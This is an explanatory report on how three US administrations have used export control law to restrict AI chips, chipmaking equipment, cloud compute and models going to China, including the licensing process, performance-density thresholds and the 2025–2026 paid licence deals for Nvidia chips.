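# How US administrations have controlled the spread of advanced AI abroad

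## US export control law and the three administrations that have used it

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and know-how may leave the country and who may receive them. The United States has had peacetime export controls since 1949, mainly to keep weapons, and civilian goods with military uses, away from rival states. Since 2018, three administrations have applied these controls to artificial intelligence: the first Trump administration (2017–2021), the Biden administration (2021–2025) and the second Trump administration (from January 2025).

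An AI model is a large file of learned numbers called model weights. Developers produce those numbers by running data through thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and anyone who runs the finished model needs chips too. A government that wants to keep advanced AI from someone abroad can therefore restrict the chips, the computing power or the model itself. Chips are the easiest to control because they are expensive goods that come from a handful of companies and have to cross a border. Computing power is harder, because a customer in one country can rent the use of chips in another without any goods moving. Models are harder still, because whoever holds the weights can copy them in minutes, and a user can get most of the benefit through a website without holding the file. US controls have spread in roughly that order. *Beyond Chips*, from the American Action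 Forum, traces them from chips and chipmaking equipment to rented cloud computing and then, in 2026, to the models of the US developer Anthropic.

### The statute and the departments

Nearly all of these controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which has no expiry date. Earlier statutes did, and Congress often let them lapse. According to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, a Congressional Research Service study (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls going for nearly 24 years before ECRA, with one break of ten months.

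The act covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian uses and military, terrorist or law-enforcement ones. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

Congress gave the export control system competing purposes. Under the United States Code's chapter on *Export Control Reform* (2019), the government restricts items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security, and it must also preserve American military superiority. But it may use controls only "to the extent necessary" and after full consideration of the economic cost, and it must keep checking that they do not damage US leadership in science and manufacturing. Congress also says there that controls work best when several countries impose them together, and are less effective when one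 country acts alone on goods that buyers can easily get elsewhere. Much of the later dispute over AI chips is about which of these aims should count for more.

BIS writes the rules and issues the licences, but other departments also have roles. The State Department licenses munitions and, with the Defense and Energy departments, reviews dual-use licence applications. Energy looks mainly at nuclear risks. The Treasury administers economic sanctions and, under a 2023 executive order by President Biden, restrictions on American investment in Chinese chips and AI. Justice Department prosecutors and Homeland Security investigators handle criminal violations. The National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy, has influence when the departments debate what the policy should be, but it has no vote on individual licences.

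Congress holds the constitutional power over foreign commerce and has delegated most of it, but it can take some back. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes a pending bill, H.R. 6875, under which certain chips could go to China only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving the licence. ECRA forbids BIS to charge any fee in connection with a licence application. That ban drew little attention until 2025, when the second Trump administration began to attach payments to chip sales in China.

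### From item to licence

Whether a US company may ship advanced GPUs to a data-centre operator in China depends on five facts set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR*: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.

A company that wants to export a product first checks whether it is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Nearly all goods of US origin are, but most publicly available technology and software is not, which matters for AI models whose developers post the weights online. If the EAR apply, the company looks for its product on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090. Goods that are subject to the EAR but not on the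 list are labelled EAR99, and most of them can go to most places without a licence. Exporters classify their own products, and a mistake does not excuse them from needing a licence.

The exporter then checks the destination. For most entries, this means consulting the Country Chart, a grid of countries and reasons for control in which an X means that a licence is required. Some entries name their destinations directly. The chip rules specify destinations by country group, mainly Country Group D:5, the list of states under a US arms embargo. China is on that list, and BIS usually adds Macau by name.

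Even if both checks are clear, the buyer or the purpose can still create a licence requirement. Even an office printer may need a licence if the customer is on a restricted list or the printer is going to a weapons programme. Someone who exports nothing can also commit an offence by financing such a programme or forwarding freight for it.

If the answers so far indicate that the company needs a licence, it checks whether a licence exception applies. An exception is a standing permission for a class of transactions, such as shipments to a US government agency. Exceptions can lift requirements based on the item and the country, but generally not those based on a forbidden user or use.

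Our company finds no exception and applies for a licence. The outcome depends on the review policy, which is the stance BIS takes towards a type of request before it considers the individual application. BIS normally grants a licence under a presumption of approval and refuses one under a presumption of denial. Under case-by-case review, it weighs the particular deal. Some lawyers treat a presumption of denial as a ban in practice, though BIS stated in October 2023 that it still leaves room for approval. The review policy can matter more than the licence requirement itself. For example, sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to Chinese buyers faced a presumption of denial until January 2026. They still need a licence, but BIS has since reviewed qualifying sales case by case, so the prospects of getting one are quite different.

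The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* sets the timetable for license applications. Within nine days, BIS approves the application, announces that it intends to deny it, returns it, or sends it to the other departments. Those departments have 30 days to recommend an answer with legal reasons, and any that miss the deadline are treated as having no objection. If they disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair, chosen by the Commerce Secretary, decides after hearing everyone. A department that disagrees with the decision has five days to appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which decides by majority vote. Further appeals go to a board of cabinet secretaries and then to the president.

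The regulations allow 90 days for this process before a case reaches the president. That period is paused while BIS waits for information from the applicant or checks the buyer abroad, and Fergusson and colleagues note that the president has no deadline. The process favours Commerce because a Defense Department official who wants to stop a sale that Commerce supports has to find increasingly senior people willing to sign each appeal.

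### Four ways to reach further

These steps suit American goods shipped from an American port. But AI chips are often made in Taiwan, engineers can pass on what they know without shipping anything, and a dangerous customer may appear long before BIS can finish a new rule. Four legal devices deal with these cases.

The **foreign direct product rule** extends US controls to goods made abroad. A foreign item can become subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is. So a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes on American machines may need a US licence before it goes to a Chinese customer, even if it never enters the United States. A separate rule covers foreign goods with more than a minimal share of controlled US parts, but an AI chip may contain no American parts, so the US relies heavily on the direct product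 rule. The version for advanced chips now applies to destinations worldwide, and the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), calls the decision to keep that reach in November 2026 a major development.

The **Entity List** names foreign companies, institutions and people whose activities BIS considers contrary to US security or foreign policy, or likely to become so. An American firm can sell an ordinary printer to most offices in China without a licence, but needs one if the office belongs to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. According to the August 2026 regulations on CustomsMobile, an interagency committee votes on each proposed change to the list within 30 days. A department that loses the vote can appeal up to the president, as it can with licence decisions.

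An **"is informed" letter** immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company, without a public rule. In May 2025, BIS told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences for sales to China, and in July it dropped the requirement after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) describes such letters as a fairly regular tool against Chinese chip buyers, and often a forerunner of public rules. The article ties the power to issue them to activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, but ECRA's general clause on notifying companies contains no such limit. This difference is relevant to the June 2026 order that made Anthropic cut off foreign users of two models. The government does not publish these letters, so outsiders usually learn of them from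 the recipients.

A **deemed export** is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. If a chip designer in California shows controlled technology to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to China. The rule does not count permanent residents and certain refugees as foreign persons. BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed-export applications in 2019, only about 4 per cent of its caseload, and 44 per cent of them concerned Chinese nationals. But at an AI laboratory with an international staff, a new control on a technology can restrict which employees may work with it.

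### The groundwork of 2018 to 2020

The first Trump administration inherited export controls on China that had been loosening for years. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), BIS had removed licence requirements as technologies became common and companies pressed for access. Until shortly before that report, it had also waived licences for many sensitive items going to civilian users in fields such as aerospace and microelectronics. The waivers depended on exporters being able to tell civilian buyers from military ones. Critics argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which puts commercial technology to military use, had made that distinction unreliable.

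ECRA, signed in August 2018, required the executive branch to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and to control them, at least by requiring a licence for exports to countries under an arms embargo. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a first attempt, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018). It listed 14 broad categories, and the one for AI had 11 entries, including computer vision, natural language processing, AI chipsets and "AI cloud technologies". It would have been unworkable as a control list, since its examples included machine translation and game playing, but it imposed no controls. BIS asked for public comments on how to find the few items within each category that were worth restricting.

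One answer came in January 2020, and it was tiny by comparison. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) created a licence requirement for software that trains a neural network to find objects in satellite and aerial pictures. To fall under the rule, a program had to do four things:

- give the user a graphical interface for marking examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house;
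- standardise the scale, colour and rotation of those examples;
- train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model suited to images, to detect the object;
- use the trained network to find the object in new imagery by matching its rotational pattern.

A program that lacked any one of these features, such as the graphical interface, was not controlled. For programs that had them all, the control was strict. It applied to exports to every country except Canada, the government reviewed license applications case by case, and the only exception was for the US government itself.

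BIS put the rule into force on the day it was published, because ECRA exempts it from the usual requirement to give notice and take comments first. The control belonged to a temporary class that lapses after a year unless BIS renews it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) renewed it a second time, for three years in total, after the United States had proposed the same control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export lists. The episode suggests that it is hard to write a control on AI software whose scope is neither trivial nor enormous. Chips proved easier to target because their performance can be measured.

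Meanwhile, the administration also targeted individual companies. In May 2019 it added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States to the Entity List, and that August it added 46 more affiliates. Sending them any item subject to the EAR now required a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) cited "reasonable cause to believe" that Huawei had acted against US security or foreign policy interests. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the listing would keep foreign-owned entities from using American technology in ways that could undermine those interests (Commerce Department, 2019).

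The listing left a large gap. Huawei designed many of its own chips and had them made in Taiwan, and a Taiwanese chip did not become subject to the EAR simply because it was sold to a listed company. In May 2020 BIS closed the gap with a foreign direct product rule written for Huawei. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the rule extended US controls to any firm anywhere that used US technology, software or equipment to produce chips for Huawei. This was probably the most consequential legal step of the period, because it let the United States use its position in chipmaking tools to block sales by foreign factories. The Biden administration later used the same method against whole classes of chips.

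In December 2020 BIS also listed SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, over its links to the Chinese military. The same month it published a list of military end users in China and Russia. Exporters needed licences to ship specified dual-use goods to anyone on that list.

Listed companies could still buy from American suppliers. BIS reportedly approved licences worth more than $100 billion for sales to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021, although actual shipments can be far smaller than licences allow. According to the Congressional Research Service, the licence review guidance for Huawei restricted 5G technology but not 4G, and the guidance for SMIC focused on the most advanced generations of chips. Companies could also reorganise. In November 2020 Huawei sold its phone brand Honor to a consortium tied to the Chinese government. BIS did not list the new company, which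 was soon buying from American suppliers again. Overall US sales of chipmaking equipment to China grew from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021.

### Timeline, 2018 to 2026

The Biden administration kept adding names to the Entity List, but its main change was to control technologies by country. From October 2022, exporting an advanced chip to China required a licence, whoever the buyer was. The second Trump administration has dropped some restrictions, sold exceptions to others and added new ones, including the first orders aimed at a company's AI models. In the table, dates from October 2022 to the end of 2025 come from the Congressional Research Service, and the entries for 2026 come from the Congressional Research Service, Just Security and Morrison Foerster.

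| Date | Administration | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | First Trump | ECRA becomes law and gives export controls a permanent legal basis. |
| November 2018 | First Trump | BIS lists AI among 14 categories of emerging technology and asks for comments. |
| May 2019 | First Trump | BIS puts Huawei and 68 affiliates on the Entity List. |
| January 2020 | First Trump | BIS requires licences for certain AI software that analyses satellite imagery. |
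| May 2020 | First Trump | BIS extends the foreign direct product rule to chips made abroad for Huawei. |
| December 2020 | First Trump | BIS puts SMIC on the Entity List and publishes its list of military end users. |
| October 2022 | Biden | BIS restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China as a whole. |
| October 2023 | Biden | BIS revises the chip thresholds to catch products designed to fall just below them. |
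| October 2024 | Biden | BIS opens its programme for pre-approved buyers to data centres worldwide. |
| December 2024 | Biden | BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory for China and lists 140 more entities. |
| January 2025 | Biden | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights. |
| April 2025 | Second Trump | BIS requires Nvidia to obtain licences to sell its H20 chip in China. |
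| May 2025 | Second Trump | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. |
| August 2025 | Second Trump | BIS approves H20 and AMD MI308 sales to China, with 15 per cent of proceeds for the government. |
| January 2026 | Second Trump | BIS moves H200-class chips for China to case-by-case review; a 25 per cent import tariff accompanies the change. |
| June 2026 | Second Trump | The government orders Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two AI models. |
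| November 2026 | Second Trump | The remote access rule takes effect, and BIS formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule. |

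## How the rules decide which chips are controlled

BIS could restrict Huawei by name, but to restrict advanced chips for all of China, it had to define an advanced chip in a way that exporters could apply to their own products, including future ones. It published a definition in October 2022, rewrote it a year later and extended it to memory in December 2024.

The process began in late August 2022, when BIS sent "is informed" letters to Nvidia and AMD, the main American designers of AI chips, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). Nvidia told investors that its letter covered the A100, then its main chip for training AI models, and the H100, which was about to succeed it. The letter also covered any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak speed and the speed of its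 links to other chips. Five weeks later, BIS based its public rule on the same two quantities.

### The October 2022 test

The rule of 7 October 2022 created ECCN 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, came to 4,800 or more;
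- it could exchange data with other chips, apart from memory, at a combined rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.

The formula includes bit length because chips can process numbers in longer or shorter formats. Shorter formats are less precise but faster, and AI models still work well with them. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers can often perform 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so a count of operations alone would depend on which format the exporter picked. Multiplying the trillions of operations by the bit length gives 4,800 in both cases. If a chip's formats gave different results, the exporter had to use the highest.

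The bandwidth condition relates to training, during which chips have to keep exchanging partial results. Because of this condition, the rules did not cover gaming graphics cards that could do arithmetic very quickly but had no fast link to other chips.

BIS justified the rule mainly on military grounds. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and in autonomous systems for radar, jamming and electronic warfare. It also cited calculations for designing and testing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and AI surveillance of Chinese citizens. Most buyers of AI chips do none of these things, but BIS, citing military-civil fusion, now shared the doubts about whether civilian and military uses in China could be separated. Those doubts are a reason to control chips for every buyer in the country, and BIS reviewed most license applications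 under a presumption of denial.

### How the A800 and H800 passed

The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links run at 600 GB/s, so it narrowly met both conditions. A chip needed a licence only if it met both, so Nvidia could avoid the control by lowering either number. It chose to slow the links. The A800, which Nvidia was offering in China by November 2022, matched the A100's computing speed but had links of 400 GB/s. The H800 followed in 2023, with the H100's speed in the formats used for AI but links of 400 GB/s instead of 900. A limit that buyers could remove with new software would not have been enough, because the rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher rate.

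Slower links make chips wait longer for each other during training. Programmers can hide part of the delay by having the chips calculate and communicate at the same time, so cutting bandwidth by a third reduces the useful work done by much less than a third. BIS reached a similar view when it reviewed the rule, writing in October 2023 that some chips outside the control offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

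### Total processing performance and performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the bandwidth condition from 3A090. (A reply to a commenter in the same document says that BIS is keeping it, but the new control text contains no such condition.) BIS replaced the old score with total processing performance (TPP), which it defined as follows:

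TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, that the chip could theoretically perform. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic step in running a neural network. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so an exporter can usually just multiply the speed on the datasheet by the bit length. The exporter then adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip. TPP uses the speed for ordinary dense data rather than the higher speed that manufacturers also advertise for "sparse" data, in which many of the numbers are zero.

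Exporters had complained that the 2022 rule never defined an "operation", and BIS agreed that the term was ambiguous. The rule also based an operation's bit length on its longest input or output, so an operation that multiplied 8-bit numbers and stored the sum in 32 bits could count as a 32-bit operation. The 2023 definition uses only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied.

BIS also added a second measure:

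Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. BIS counts only the area of processing dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in modern processors. A designer therefore cannot lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap silicon made with an older process.

The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose a designer cuts a chip with a TPP of 4,800 into three chips of 1,600 each. Each has a third of the speed, but also a third of the area, so the density does not change. The thresholds combine the two measures:

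| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

Dividing 4,800 by 5.92 gives 811 square millimetres, close to the size of the A100. So BIS in effect took the most powerful chip that its old rule had allowed as a benchmark and restricted smaller chips with the same performance per square millimetre.

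Data-centre chips under 3A090.a face the full licence requirement. Chips under 3A090.b are weaker, but a developer with enough money could still train large models on them. BIS allowed exporters to ship 3A090.b chips to China under a new licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter notifies BIS in advance, and BIS and the other departments have 25 calendar days to object. The exception does not cover sales to military users.

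The rules are less strict for consumer products. A chip neither designed nor marketed for data centres is exempt from both entries if its TPP is below 4,800. At 4,800 or more it falls under 3A090.a, but the exporter can use the notification route. A computer falls under 4A090 if it contains even one controlled chip. One commenter asked BIS to drop this rule for civilian machines, but BIS refused because exporters could then evade the chip control by shipping the chips inside computers. BIS did say it would not class products such as DNA sequencers as computers for this purpose.

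### Which Nvidia chips the thresholds catch

The following table applies the 2022 and 2023 tests to six Nvidia products. The speeds are for dense 16-bit arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second, and the die areas are approximate.

| Chip | Speed | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Links (GB/s) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | Controlled | 3A090.a |
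| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | Not controlled | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Controlled | 3A090.a |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | Not controlled | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| RTX 4090 | 330 | 5,280 | 609 | 8.7 | 64 | Not controlled | 3A090.a, notification possible |

The 2023 rule covered the A800 and H800 because it no longer exempted chips with slow links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, a new chip for the Chinese market.

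Nvidia's H20 falls just outside 3A090.b, which shows how closely a designer can work to a published rule. Its TPP is 2,368, 32 points below the 2,400 at which a density of only 1.6 would bring it under the control. Below 2,400, a chip stays outside the control as long as its density is under 3.2, so a chip as fast as the H20 needs a die of more than 740 square millimetres. Nvidia used the H100's 814-square-millimetre die and disabled much of it. The formula counts the whole die, including the disabled parts, so the H20's density is 2.9. An equally fast chip with a die of 740 square millimetres or less would have been cheaper, but it would have fallen under 3A090.b.

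The 2023 thresholds don't measure how fast a chip reads from its memory or exchanges data with other chips. The H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's total processing performance (TPP), which makes it a poor chip for training. But it has the H100's full 900 GB/s links to other chips, and it reads from its memory at about 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 GB/s for the standard H100. Memory speed matters when people use a finished model, because the chip has to fetch a large share of the model's weights to produce each word or part of a word, and the fetching often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 can therefore rival the H100 at some of this work.

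The RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia sells to gamers, has a TPP above 4,800, so the consumer exemption does not apply. Rather than use the notification procedure for China, Nvidia released the RTX 4090D, which is about a tenth slower and has a TPP of roughly 4,700.

### High-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a component of AI chips made of stacked memory dies placed right beside the processor. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that a faster processor needs correspondingly faster memory, or it sits idle waiting for data. Chinese designers of AI chips relied on imported HBM, and BIS wanted to slow their progress.

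TPP cannot measure memory, because memory stores data and does not calculate. BIS therefore created a new entry, 3A090.c, based on memory bandwidth density, which is the rate at which a stack delivers data, in GB/s, divided by its area in square millimetres. The control applies above 2. An HBM3 stack delivers about 819 GB/s from an area of 110 to 120 square millimetres, a density of about 7. According to BIS, every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold, while ordinary computer memory fell far below it. BIS chose density over plain bandwidth for the same reason as with processors, because a chipmaker could otherwise avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost.

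The new entry covers HBM stacks sold separately. If a manufacturer has already packaged the HBM with a processor, the entry does not apply, and control depends on the processor's own TPP and density. A Chinese company could no longer freely import HBM to put in its own AI chip, but it could still buy an H20 with HBM inside. BIS closed one loophole by keeping the control on stacks attached to a simple interface chip. It also ruled out the notification procedure for HBM because buyers might divert the stacks into advanced AI chips. The foreign direct product rule extends the control to stacks made abroad, which is essential because South Korean companies make most of the world's HBM.

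China can also get advanced chips by making them, so BIS restricts chipmaking equipment too. The October 2022 rule required licences for some of this equipment, and for Americans who support advanced chip production in China, even if they cannot tell what the chips are for. BIS added more machines in October 2023. Chinese factories kept buying equipment made in other countries, so in December 2024 BIS added two more foreign direct product rules. One covers specified machines going to Macau or any country in Group D:5, and the other covers a wider range of equipment for certain companies on the Entity List. BIS found American tools to be so common in chip factories that it presumes the manufacturer of any chip used at least one. A foreign machine can therefore fall under these rules just because it contains a chip. The rules largely exempt exports from a list of countries whose governments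 can impose their own controls. The equipment controls also affect how much the chip thresholds matter, because if China can make a chip in quantity, banning its sale there mostly reduces American companies' sales.

### The dispute over fixed thresholds

Exporters, and the foreign factories and distributors that US rules reach, need a test they can apply from a chip's datasheet without asking the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The 2022 rule used a formula, but one commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule. The commenter warned that smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or give up lawful sales to be safe. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation. In 2024 it conceded that narrowly targeted controls tend to be more complex than broad ones.

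A weakness of these limits is that designers can work out how to stay just below them, as they did with the A800, H20 and RTX 4090D. The same problem arose with the rules on chip factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had defined advanced memory production by the size of a chip's features, using a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. BIS explained that factories could greatly improve their memory without meeting that definition, by arranging the cells more compactly or stacking them. In December 2024 it switched to limits on the area of each memory cell and the amount of memory per square millimetre.

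A limit should be judged by how much worse the permitted chip is than the forbidden one, even when a company designs a chip to fall just within it. By that standard the 2022 test did badly, because Nvidia could meet it by reducing performance that buyers could largely do without. The 2023 test did much better for training, since the H20 has 85 per cent less TPP than the H100. It did far less to limit chips for running models, which is the best argument for measuring memory bandwidth too.

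The second Trump administration has partly accepted that argument without changing the chip thresholds. Nvidia said that the licence order it received in April 2025 covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. The January 2026 rule on the H200 set ceilings on both TPP and memory bandwidth (6,500 GB/s) for chips that qualify for case-by-case review. A memory threshold in 3A090 itself would have made the H20 harder to design, though designers could also aim just below that threshold.

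Fixed thresholds also become outdated as chips improve. In 2022, the TPP limit of 4,800 was just under the score of Nvidia's main AI chip. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, has a TPP of about 36,000. Consumer chips have improved too. Nvidia's best gaming card of 2020, the RTX 3090, had a TPP of about 2,270, and the RTX 4090 more than doubled that two years later. BIS wrote the consumer exemption to keep the control from gradually spreading to ordinary products, and it asked the public how to refine the limits, but the exemption itself stops at a fixed TPP of 4,800.

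Whether the thresholds should rise depends on what the control is for. If the goal is to keep China a certain distance behind, they should rise as American chips improve, or the gap will widen with every generation. The Biden administration wanted the gap to widen. In September 2022 its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, rejected the old aim of staying a couple of generations ahead and said the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. A frozen threshold serves that goal because it gets stricter as chips improve.

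Chinese production is another reason to raise the performance thresholds. In its 2023 rule, BIS described the controls as aimed at "key gateway items" that Chinese companies need and that China does not make. Once Chinese factories can supply a class of chip in large numbers, American chips of that class no longer fit this description. But while Chinese output remains small, imports still add to China's total computing power, so one Chinese chip model that passes 4,800 is not by itself enough reason to raise the threshold.

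There is also a case for lowering the thresholds or adding new ones, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same hardware. TPP measures what a chip can do in theory. A team that makes its model work well with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones can roughly double a chip's useful output without changing its TPP. The amount of useful AI work that buyers can get from chips below the thresholds therefore grows even if the thresholds stay the same.

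The obvious remedy is to revise the rules often. In *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (October 2023), the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg cited press reports that BIS would update them at least once a year. But frequent revision is hard on companies, which may spend a year designing a product for China and then suddenly lose the market, as happened with the A800 and H800. If BIS gives companies longer notice, Chinese buyers can use the time to stockpile. When exporters asked for more time to prepare for the 2022 rule, BIS said a six-month delay would have let Chinese companies buy up key equipment and parts. BIS can prevent stockpiling by sending a letter to a single manufacturer, but other companies cannot plan around such letters.

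### The thresholds in force in December 2026

The second Trump administration appears to have kept all the numbers in 3A090.a and 3A090.b that the Biden administration set in October 2023. It has mostly changed who needs a licence and how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on applications. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) amended the parts of the EAR on licence review and applications but not the control list, and it took its definition of TPP from the existing notes to 3A090. In April, BIS (2026) kept a presumption that certain chips from contract manufacturers fall under 3A090.a, changing only a date in it.

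The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made much larger changes in November, but Morrison Foerster's list of them includes no new limits for individual chips. The rule also applies TPP to whole data centres, with a threshold of 12,000,000. The memory entry, 3A090.c, remains in place, but the data-centre control does not apply to it.

The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the 3A090.a limit, so it remains controlled. The H20 remains below the published thresholds, so BIS imposed a licence requirement on it in 2025 through a letter to Nvidia.

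## Selling restricted chips to China, from refusal to paid licences

Under the Biden administration's presumption of denial, a Chinese company that wanted a chip above the thresholds could expect a refusal, even if it offered to pay more or accept inspections. Officials argued about where to set the thresholds, but they did not sell licences to exceed them. Nvidia could sell as many chips below the thresholds as it liked. Most of these sales were of the H20, and the company took $17 billion in revenue from China in the year to January 2025, about 13 per cent of its total.

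The second Trump administration first tightened this policy. Within nine months it had reversed itself, asked for a share of the proceeds from chip sales and agreed to let China buy a much better chip.

### The H20 order and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and a few days later said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia told investors that the government was worried about the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company had built up stock and ordered parts for a product with almost no other market, since buyers elsewhere could get faster chips. It warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion but wrote off only $4.5 billion, because it could reuse some of the materials. AMD expected to lose up to $800 million on its own chip for China, the MI308.

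In mid-July, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave two reasons. The sales were part of the trade agreement under which China resumed exports of rare earth magnets, and selling Chinese developers enough chips, though not the best ones, would keep them dependent on American technology. These reasons don't fit together well, because the first makes the sales a concession to China and the second makes them something the United States wanted anyway.

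In August Trump told reporters that he had asked Nvidia for 20 per cent of its H20 revenue from China and that Huang had talked him down to 15. AMD accepted the same share for the MI308. In its filings that month, Nvidia said only that officials had "expressed an expectation" of 15 per cent or more, and that the government had published no regulation requiring it. Beijing discouraged purchases, so the arrangement involved little money. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter to late October 2025, 15 per cent of which is $7.5 million.

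### The January 2026 rule on the H200

Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea in October 2025. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the United States received 25 per cent. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

Allowing the H200 was a much bigger step than allowing the H20. One H200 has more arithmetic capacity than six H20s, which makes it far better for training models.

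The Bureau of Industry and Security turned the announcement into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The chip figures that follow are approximate.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
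| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 |
| **Ceiling for case-by-case review** | **21,000** | **6,500** |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 |

BIS apparently set the TPP ceiling to fit just above the MI325X. It is more than four times the licensing threshold of 4,800.

Passing both tests only means that the application is considered without a presumption of denial. The exporter must also certify several things, or the presumption applies again.

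Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The preamble in the Federal Register (2026) expresses this cap in shipments and the regulation itself in combined total processing performance, but the two are equivalent for a single model. The count starts from when the chip first went on sale. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s to US customers since 2024, it could send 500,000 to China, even if most of the US sales were made long ago. The cap also closes this route to any chip designed only for China, because such a chip has no US shipments.

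The supply condition requires the exporter to certify that the sale will not delay any US customer's order for any of its advanced chips, including future orders. The exporter must also show that chip factories will not divert capacity from products for American users. This would be very hard to satisfy if read literally. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, uses closely related processes for the H200 and Blackwell, so almost any production line making one could be making the other. BIS therefore decides how strict the condition is in practice.

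Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory may test a sample, which it picks itself. It must not have a financial interest in any party to the deal, and BIS can disqualify it at any time.

**Customers.** The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military or weapons use and that no company on the Entity List is involved. It describes the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter has to name any intended remote users from China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran. Such a buyer may not pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

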